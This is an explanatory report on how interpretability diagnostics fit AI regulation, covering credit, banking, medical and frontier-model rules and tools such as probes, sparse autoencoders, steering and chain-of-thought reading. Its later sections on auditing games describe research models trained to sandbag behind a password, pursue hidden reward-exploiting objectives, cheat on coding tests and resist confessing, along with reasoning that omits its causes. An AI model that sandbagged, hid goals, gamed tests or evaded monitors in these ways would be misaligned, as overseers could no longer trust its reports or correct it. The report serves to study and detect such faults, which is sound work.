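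| Law or commitment | What it requires | Outside check | Who chooses the test method |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports | No independent audit required | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No independent audit required | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with an annual audit | Independent auditor from 2028 | The developer for its own tests; the auditor, within general auditing standards, for the audit |
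| California SB 813 | Criteria for designating verification organisations; no audit duty for developers | Voluntary use of a designated organisation | The organisation proposes methods in its application |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | State agency keeps the registry | The law regulates auditors, not their choice of test |
| White House accord | Internal controls on capabilities and alignment (voluntary) | Outside auditor or evaluator | The companies and their auditors |

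### Federal attempts to override state law

State requirements are useful to a standards writer only if they remain in force. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a proposed policy statement that federal law could displace conflicting state AI laws. Neither measure repeals a state statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to displace state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

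Congress could override state laws with a federal one. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the Illinois law. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal bill. The full text was not yet public at the end of November.

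The revised bill could create a new use for diagnostics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the bill would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

Industry representatives want a national rule because different state definitions and duties raise compliance costs. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year override at a debate in December, arguing that the technology changes too quickly. Both concerns apply to diagnostics. A developer would not want to run three versions of the same test for three states, but a single federal test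 could become obsolete before Congress replaced it.

For now, federal testing of frontier models before release is voluntary. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary review framework. A diagnostics standard developed from NIST's work on testing would therefore be binding only where state law or a contract required it.

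### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The frontier laws address whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe in any of its uses, while US credit law covers individual lending decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone a loan must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

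The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. In the ISO/IEC terms introduced earlier, the applicant is entitled to the rationale for the decision, not just a plausible justification.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons. Both suit a scorecard, a traditional model that awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average, either among people who barely passed or among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it.

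The two permitted methods compare a rejected applicant either with people who just passed or with all applicants, and they can give the same person different main reasons. Suppose she scored 10 points for payment history, 25 for income and 19 for length of employment. If people who just passed averaged 40, 30 and 20, her largest shortfall is 30 points in payment history, so that becomes the first reason. If all applicants averaged 18, 35 and 20, she falls short by 10 points in income and 8 in payment history, so income comes first.

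The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, so a lender could use a diagnostic when its model is a neural network, which does not award separate points for income or payment history. The lender might again use a black-box test that changes one factor at a time, but the results can be misleading when factors depend on each other. For example, raising an applicant's income while leaving her debts unchanged may have a different effect from changing both. A standard for this duty would have to specify which changes to test and how to rank the results.

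The acceptable error also differs from that in a frontier test. If a diagnostic finds the right reasons for 95% of 100,000 rejected applicants, it still gives 5,000 people the wrong ones. A lender can estimate this error rate by testing the diagnostic on many decisions with known causes, but a frontier developer looking for a backdoor learns little from high average accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Model validation in banks

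Bank supervisors assess the whole model, but normally in a defined use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that describes model validation as verifying that a model performs as expected for its purpose. Under the guidance, people independent of the model's developers and users should challenge its assumptions and have enough influence to get the model changed.

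Validation under SR 11-7 has three elements, which would apply to a credit model as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness:** the validators examine the design, the data and the choice of variables. They might find that the model treats a missing income figure as a sign of wealth.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank checks that the model still works when customers or economic conditions change.
- **Outcomes analysis:** the bank compares predictions with results. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 6% did, the bank needs to find out why.

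A diagnostic fits best in the first element, where it could show validators which relationships an opaque model has learned. It may also help explain a bad result in the third.

In April 2026, US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk and excluded generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which can carry out a series of actions). The guidance therefore offers little basis for requiring a diagnostic on a bank's chatbot, or for choosing one, even though a language model is much harder to inspect than a traditional scorecard. Banks must still operate safely and comply with consumer law when they use these systems.

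The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It did not exclude generative AI when it was published in 2023. It lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when assessing an AI model's complexity.

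Under SS1/23, a bank could reasonably put an opaque model through more intensive validation than a transparent one. A diagnostic that reliably explained the opaque model's behaviour might reduce the other checks needed. But SS1/23 does not name a diagnostic or set an acceptable error rate, so the bank would have to persuade its own validators, and later its supervisor, that the diagnostic justified fewer checks.

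The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national securities regulators, issued a supervisory toolkit on AI in 2026. IOSCO cannot bind brokers or fund managers directly, so a diagnostic would become a requirement for them only if a national regulator adopted it in its own rules or supervision.

### Interpreting the output of a medical device

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One of them calls for attention to how well users can interpret a device's output and to the performance of the person and the model together, rather than the model alone.

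Suppose software examines a chest X-ray and displays "0.7" for pneumonia. A doctor may take this to mean a 70% chance of disease, although the manufacturer never matched the score to real probabilities. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices explain in the labelling what the output means and how to use it. The manufacturer would also need evidence that doctors understand the explanation.

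A diagnostic might add a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the score. The manufacturer should then test whether covering the marked area changes the score, and whether doctors make fewer mistakes with the map than without it. A map could pass the first test and fail the second if doctors trusted it too much.

Explanations can determine whether software counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, but it could cover a program that suggests a drug from a patient's records and shows the clinical guideline it applied. If an opaque model suggested the drug and a second program found a suitable guideline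 afterwards, the doctor would not see the real basis for the suggestion. A diagnostic could test for this by changing the facts that the guideline depends on and checking whether the recommendation changes.

### The legal position in the United Kingdom

No UK statute requires a frontier developer to assess catastrophic risks, publish a framework or hire an auditor. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, so it can try new diagnostics without waiting for a legal standard. But it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so a developer can refuse a test that needs its model's weights.

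Under UK data protection law, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give them information about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. These duties apply to a lender or employer whether it uses a simple scorecard or a language model.

In its guidance on AI decisions, the Information Commissioner's Office describes six kinds of explanation. The rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The other five cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, how it addressed fairness, how well the system performs and what effects it may have. A diagnostic could help most with explaining the rationale and performance, but it cannot establish who in the organisation is responsible for correcting a bad decision.

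The guidance also advises organisations to use an opaque model only if they have considered the risks and can add tools that help people interpret it. A British lender that chooses a neural network over a scorecard should therefore expect the regulator to ask which interpretation tool it uses and how it knows the tool's explanations are correct.

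## Choosing a diagnostic for the question asked

A lender that has to name its interpretation tool can choose from several families, each producing a different kind of evidence. The right choice depends mainly on which of three questions the regulator needs answered.

A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model rejected her, so the answer has to be true of her case. The AI Office may want to know whether a model has a particular fault, such as a backdoor, so the answer has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. A retailer that screens messages for personal data has to show that its monitor works in use. This requires error rates on the kind of messages customers send, and an explanation of how the monitor works can't replace them.

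### Feature attribution with LIME and SHAP

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a single output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, need only black-box access, and an analyst can run them with standard software and little effort.

To explain a credit score, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores, and the copies closest to the original count most. The weights are the explanation, so a large negative weight on arrears means that more arrears lower the score for people much like this applicant.

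SHAP compares the applicant with a baseline, such as an average applicant. It replaces the baseline values with hers one at a time and records how much each replacement changes the score. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders or a sample of them. Suppose the average applicant scores 600 and this one scores 500. If her low income is entered first, it lowers the score by 40 points and her arrears then lower it by 60. If her arrears are entered first, they lower it by 80 points and her income then lowers it by 20. Averaging the two orders, SHAP attributes 30 points of the drop to income and 70 to arrears.

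These figures describe how the score responds to changes around one case, not how the model calculated it. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) classes both methods as correlational and approximate. Some of the altered files will also describe implausible people, such as someone with no income and a large mortgage, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. According to Sengupta and colleagues, SHAP can be gamed so that harmless features seem important while the model bases its decisions on sensitive ones. For example, the model might recognise the unrealistic files and apply a fair-looking rule only to them. An examiner can check for this by changing the sensitive attribute in complete, realistic files and recording whether the score changes. She should also repeat the analysis with other baselines, because a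 different baseline can produce a different main reason, as with the two comparison groups in the commentary on Regulation B.

### Counterfactual input tests

In a counterfactual input test, the examiner changes an input, such as an applicant's arrears, and runs the model again. A credit model normally gives the same score to the same file, so one run per change is enough. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the examiner has to compare how often a behaviour occurs across repeated runs before and after the change.

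*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure. The software collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a second language model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function that returns random numbers, and it stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had evidently inferred the range from the parameter names rather than the arithmetic.

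A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars and required no access to the model's weights. The result supports a causal claim, but only for the change the examiner made and the prompts she tried. It does not show which part of the model produced the error.

The usual mistake is to change several things at once. If an examiner removes a sentence about a customer's nationality and the text also becomes shorter and less formal, any of these three changes could explain a new answer. Some behaviour is also so unstable that almost any rewording changes it. The examiner can detect both problems with a control edit, which changes a similar amount of text but leaves the suspected cause in place. If the behaviour still changes, she has not found the cause.

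She also needs a rule for what counts as a change. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. A technical standard could likewise set two limits and treat results between them as inconclusive.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns the activations for a piece of text into a score between 0 and 1:

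p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. To compute w·x, the software multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If w·x + b is 2, the score p is about 0.88, and if it is −2, p is about 0.12. The probe flags the text when p is above a chosen threshold.

To train a probe, developers need labelled examples and access to activations at one layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running the probe takes little extra computation if the product already uses the model, because the model computes the activations anyway.

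A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to the label, but not that the model uses this information. Suppose a developer trains a probe for deception on examples in which the deceptive answers happen to be longer. The probe may have learned to detect length. The examiner can test for this with short deceptive answers and long honest ones. To claim that the model acts on what the probe detects, she also has to change the activations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends such an intervention after any probing result. The retailer doesn't need it, because a personal-data monitor only has to classify the message correctly.

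A probe can also fail on long texts. Many probes average the activations across a whole text, so a single telephone number in a long document hardly changes the average. *Speculative Probing* (2026) tested this by inserting personal data into half of a set of roughly 2,000-token documents. A probe that read one combined set of activations per document classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly, while two detectors that took account of position classified all 100 correctly. A simple check is to run the probe on texts as long as those it will process in use, with the target item at different positions.

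### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts that are labelled in its training data, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that nobody has labelled. A single activation is often involved in many unrelated concepts, which makes raw activations hard to read. The autoencoder rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token.

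It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations x into the features f, and a decoder uses f to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active or active features become stronger. The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes variants that instead allow only a fixed number of active features.

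The choice of λ affects which features appear. Suppose one solution has a reconstruction error of 0.30 and its features add up to 4, while another has an error of 0.05 and its features add up to 9. The sparser solution has the lower loss when λ is 0.1 (0.70 versus 0.95), but the more detailed solution has the lower loss when λ is 0.01 (0.14 versus 0.34).

The features start out unlabelled, so a person or another language model reads the passages where each feature is most active and writes a label such as "telephone number". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe labelling as the slowest and least reliable stage. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active, but a label can pass by describing something that merely tends to occur in the same passages.

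The features a sparse autoencoder finds may change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the random starting numbers. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starts. An auditor who reports that a model has a "deception feature" should therefore retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the feature reappears.

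She should also repeat the procedure on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, very few features recurred between training runs, compared with a large share for the trained GPT-2. Automatic labels could still score well on the random model, so a convincing label is weak evidence by itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a related control, an autoencoder with some of its parts fixed at random values. If this control does as well as the trained autoencoder, she can conclude little about the model from the result.

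A stable, well-labelled feature can still have gaps. Lan and colleagues warn of absorption, in which a feature does not activate on some cases that fit its label. For example, a "telephone number" feature may miss Tokyo numbers because a more specific feature activates instead. The auditor can find such gaps by collecting many kinds of telephone numbers and counting how many activate the feature.

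### Building the personal-data probe

The probe that Rakuten adopted combines both methods. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into features, and a classifier takes those features as input. A retailer could build a similar probe as follows; the technical details come from Goodfire.

1. The developers decide what counts. They need a rule for borderline cases, such as the telephone number of a company's front desk.
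2. They have a language model write artificial messages, and they label each token with one of the probe's four types of personal data or as harmless.
3. They split the messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens, run them through Llama 3.1 8B and save the activations for each token. Rakuten's main autoencoder reads layer 12.
4. The autoencoder, which they have trained beforehand on general text, turns the activations for each token into 32,768 features.
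5. They train a classifier on the features and labels. Goodfire used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A simpler version would put the features into the logistic formula above.
6. They choose a threshold on a separate set of labelled messages.
7. They fix the threshold and test the probe on real messages that played no part in the earlier steps.

For a probe that gives each item one score, step 6 might produce the results below. The figures are invented.

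| Threshold | Missed per 1,000 items of personal data | False alarms per 1,000 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 58 |

The illustrative acceptance rule for the retailer allowed 10 misses and 20 false alarms per 1,000, so only the threshold of 0.20 would pass. A different rule would favour another threshold for the same probe. Rakuten's priority was to avoid misses, whereas Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, gave false alarms the most weight. Harmful requests in that field closely resemble ordinary security work, and a monitor that stops too many legitimate users is of little use. Choosing the threshold is partly a policy decision, and a standard should specify who makes it.

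Kramár and colleagues also took their test data from different sources than the data they used to set the threshold. If the retailer used the same kind of message for both, the probe could perform better in the test than it would with real customers.

### Activation patching and circuits

An examiner can use activation patching to test whether one component of a model affects a particular output. She needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt would replace Dallas with Oakland. She also needs a metric, such as the model's raw score for "Austin" minus its raw score for "Sacramento".

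She runs the clean prompt and saves the activations. Then she runs the corrupted prompt twice, once as it is and once with a single component's activation replaced by the saved one. The patching score is:

patching score = metric after inserting the clean activation − metric before

Suppose the metric is 4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. When the examiner patches component A, the metric on the corrupted prompt rises to 2, but when she patches component B instead, it rises only to −2.5.

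| Component | Metric before | Metric after | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | −3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

Component A restores 5 of the 7 points that separate the two prompts, so it probably carries information about the state. Component B contributes little. The examiner repeats this for many components, which requires software that can read and change activations while the model runs.

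A badly chosen corrupted prompt can mislead her. If she replaced Dallas with random letters, the model would process text unlike what it normally receives, and a high score for component A might mean only that it detects the name of a city. Lan and colleagues add that the ranking of components by importance can change with the metric, for example when researchers use probabilities instead of raw scores. She can address both problems by repeating the test with several kinds of corrupted prompt and more than one metric, and reporting how much the ranking changes.

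Components with high scores are only candidates for a circuit. The examiner still has to remove each one from the proposed circuit and check that the circuit then reproduces the model's behaviour less well. Otherwise, the circuit may include components that don't contribute to that behaviour.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more readable network to imitate parts of the original model, then draw a graph of the steps that lead to one answer. Šekrst and Geld describe a case in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

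The intervention matters because the graph describes the imitation, which can reach the same answers as the original by a different route, for instance by skipping intermediate steps. Šekrst and Geld consider the Dallas experiment the best standard available because the researchers measured the effect in the original model's output, although the features they changed belonged to the imitation.

Meeting this standard takes a great deal of human work for each prompt, as well as the computing power to train the imitation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software available for popular open-weight models, but described the graphs as revealing the model's steps only "(partially)". A circuit also explains only one behaviour on a selected set of prompts. A provider could cite it in technical documentation as evidence about that behaviour, but hardly as a description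 of the system's general logic.

### Steering

Patching copies activations from another run of the model. Steering pushes them in a direction that the examiner has chosen. She might average the activations for texts that express a concept, subtract the average for texts that do not, and call the difference d. While the model runs, she adds d to its activations:

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

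Here h is the original activation, ‖h‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the push.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, steered Claude Opus 4.6 while it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model would normally end the next line with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the researchers applied a steering direction from "rabbit" to "mouse". When they steered strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

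Successfully steering a model by pushing its activations in a particular direction shows that activations in that direction can affect the output, but not what they represent. Šekrst and Geld argue that the model may simply respond to the added content as it would to an extra instruction in the prompt.

A regulator could use steering to look for behaviour that a model conceals during tests. Suppose an examiner suppresses the direction that seems to represent "this is a test", and a well-behaved model begins to give dangerous advice. She might have uncovered hidden behaviour, or she might have damaged the model by steering it too strongly. To check, she can steer it equally strongly in several random directions. If the dangerous advice appears then too, the effect isn't specific to the suspected direction. She should also try many kinds of prompt, since Lan and colleagues report that steering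 can become less effective on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

### Describing activations in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe in words what a model's activations contain. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second, shortened copy turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. The developers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text and penalised departures from that style to keep the descriptions readable.

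The tool has helped find real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

However, the training rewards a description if the activation can be recovered from it, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld compare this to identifying something without explaining it, since a text can single out the right activation and still misdescribe what it does. The developers acknowledge that the tool's descriptions contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. The developers also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the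 descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced such errors in an open model, Qwen3-8B. Towards the end of training, they used another model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method can correct only claims that can be checked against the text, so it protects less against false statements about the model's reasoning.

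They also looked for a way to cover long conversations with less computation, because describing every token takes too much. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but the best length for the stretch depends on the fault. A secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply became harder to find as the stretch grew. Signs that the model represented a record as invented became easier to find, until the stretch was longer than the invented passage. An examiner would therefore have to guess how much text a fault spans before choosing a length.

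Related tools called activation oracles answer an examiner's questions about activations. Both kinds of tool require access to activations and training additional models, but reading the results takes little expertise. Because the results are in fluent English, readers can mistake them for findings. Karvonen and colleagues examined descriptions of cases in which a particular part of the prompt had caused a behaviour, and found that the descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases. An auditor can use a description to decide what to investigate, but needs another method, such as a counterfactual input test, to support a conclusion.

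### Reading the model's chain of thought

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An examiner can read it without access to weights or activations if the developer gives her the full text and not just a summary. She might find a plan to cheat on a task, or the reason a loan assistant gave for recommending a refusal. A second model can read far more of this text than people could.

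A model's written reasoning can omit what decided its answer. Examiners test for this by asking a question with and without a misleading hint. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in models' responses to ordinary prompts without planted hints. Bazzani and Mossing mention a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where a natural language autoencoder indicated that the model was reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's output referred to grading.

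In 2026 OpenAI's documentation for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought can be monitored, compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI still announced that it would deploy the new model, with additional monitoring of its reasoning.

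A good result for one model therefore does not carry over to its successor, so a regulator that accepts this kind of evidence should require new tests with each release. The decline also matters for the EU's Code of Practice, which gives a legible reasoning trace as an example of a technique that increases transparency, because a legible trace can still leave out the reason for the answer.

### Matching the tools to the questions

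The table shows what each tool can contribute once it has passed the relevant checks.

| Tool | Access | Why did the model make this decision? | Does the model have this fault? | Does a monitor work in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Black-box | Estimates each input's share in one result | Weak evidence, limited to the cases examined | Can show which words set off a false alarm |
| Counterfactual input test | Black-box | Shows which changes would alter the result | Confirms or rules out a suspected trigger | Shows whether rewording evades the monitor |
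| Linear probe | Activations | Little, since the model may not use what the probe detects | Can flag a fault if labelled examples exist | Can serve as the monitor |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, plus training a second network | Suggests which concepts were present | Can turn up faults nobody had listed | Can supply a probe's inputs and help explain its errors |
| Patching and circuits | Reading and changing activations | Locates components that affected the output | Tests whether a suspected mechanism causes the fault | Seldom useful |
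| Steering | Reading and changing activations | Tests whether a suspected internal state matters | May bring out concealed behaviour | Can generate difficult test cases |
| Natural language descriptions | Activations, plus training further models | Suggests reasons to test | Suggests faults to test for | Too expensive for every token |
| Chain of thought | Full reasoning text | Gives a stated reason, possibly incomplete | Can reveal an openly stated plan | Can serve as the text a monitor reads; needs new tests for each model |

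To explain a refused loan, a bank will usually do best with a counterfactual input test, which anyone who can run the model can do by changing an input and checking whether the decision changes. This answers the applicant's question directly, and the Court of Justice has indicated that this kind of explanation may be enough. White-box tools add little here. When Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model access to sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, none of these tools helped it predict whether a change to the prompt would alter a behaviour.

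The strongest reason to look inside a model is to find a hidden fault, because the examiner may not know which input to try. She would normally need one tool to suggest a possible fault and another to test for it. For example, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language description could suggest that the model behaves differently when a message contains a certain date. She could then change the date and count how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour changes with the date, she has evidence of a fault without having to rely on the first tool. If nothing changes, the suggestion may have been false, or the trigger may also require a condition she has not found, so the failed test does not show that the model is free of the fault.

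An examiner can test a monitor without knowing how it works, by counting its errors on labelled messages from real use. The retailer's probe might meet the acceptance rule even if it relies on a feature that nobody can explain. Knowing how the probe works becomes useful when the messages change, such as when the retailer opens a shop in a new country, because the developers can predict which kinds of personal data it is likely to miss and collect test messages for them.

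## Measuring how often a diagnostic is right

To count a diagnostic's errors, an examiner needs cases with known answers. For the retailer's probe, people create these by marking every item of personal data in a set of messages. The examiner can then calculate sensitivity, the share of real faults that the diagnostic flags, and specificity, the share of fault-free cases that it passes. A probe that flags 900 of 1,000 messages containing personal data has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also passes 990 of 1,000 messages without any, its specificity is 99%. The examiner needs both figures because a probe that flagged every message would have perfect sensitivity but couldn't show which messages contained personal data.

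For faults in a whole model, such as a backdoor or sandbagging, researchers usually have no known answer to check a diagnosis against. So they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They call this experiment an auditing game.

### How an auditing game works

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report on a game in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tried to tell sandbagging models from benign ones. It had six steps:

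1. A red team of three or four people prepared five models by retraining existing ones. Some learned to underperform on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The others were benign, but the red team could give them harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.
2. The red team had to show that each model was what it claimed. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one of the tests, which ruled out a real lack of ability. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from.
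3. A blue team of three or four people received the five models and their test results, along with a weaker model that it knew to be benign. It did not know how the red team had trained the five.
4. The blue team investigated for a fixed time. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. It then had another 80, in which it could also train the models.
5. For each model and test, the blue team stated how likely it thought sandbagging was, and it submitted its evidence.
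6. A referee compared the answers with the truth. To win, the blue team had to rate every sandbagging model at 90% or more and every benign one at 50% or less, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee could follow.

The blue team lost. In the first phase it classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbagging models (a sensitivity of 1 in 2) and wrongly flagged all three benign ones (a specificity of 0 in 3). Calling every model benign would have got three right. Probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but the decoys also triggered them.

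Training the models helped the blue team find the sandbagging model it had missed, though the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A single correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities. A regulator could require this step without relying on a sandbagging detector.

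### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

Taylor and colleagues took the idea from an earlier game at Anthropic. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to exploit the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams found it by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques used in the game.

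This is the best-known success for white-box auditing, but it gives a regulator little data for calculating accuracy. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and because they used several techniques, the number that succeeded does not show how much the autoencoder helped. The game also had no benign decoys, so it could not measure false alarms. The same people could not play it again because they now knew the answer.

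### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues solved the last of these problems by replacing the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into four copies, two using sample conversations and two using documents that described it. They then trained one copy in each pair mildly against confessing and the other more strongly, producing 56 models in all.

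The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In the baseline, it could only chat with the model and set its instructions. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second model checked whether any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
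| Many generated prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model has to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated black-box auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The white-box tools helped only with the easier models. Among models given the milder training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

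An average can hide a tool's value for a particular fault. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the copy trained on documents with milder concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. In models that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. To learn how well a diagnostic works, a regulator should therefore test it together with the people or software that will use it.

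The agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses as long as the tenth was right, and every model had a planted behaviour to find. AuditBench therefore measures a generous form of sensitivity and does not measure specificity. An auditor who reported ten possible faults in every product would be of little help to a company that had to respond to them.

### A test with behaviours that nobody planted

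In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested white-box tools on behaviours that had arisen in ordinary models. They turned the results of their automated counterfactual tests into claims, for example that renaming two parameters would change how often Gemma-3-27B misstated a range. Because they had already made each edit and counted the responses, they knew which claims were true.

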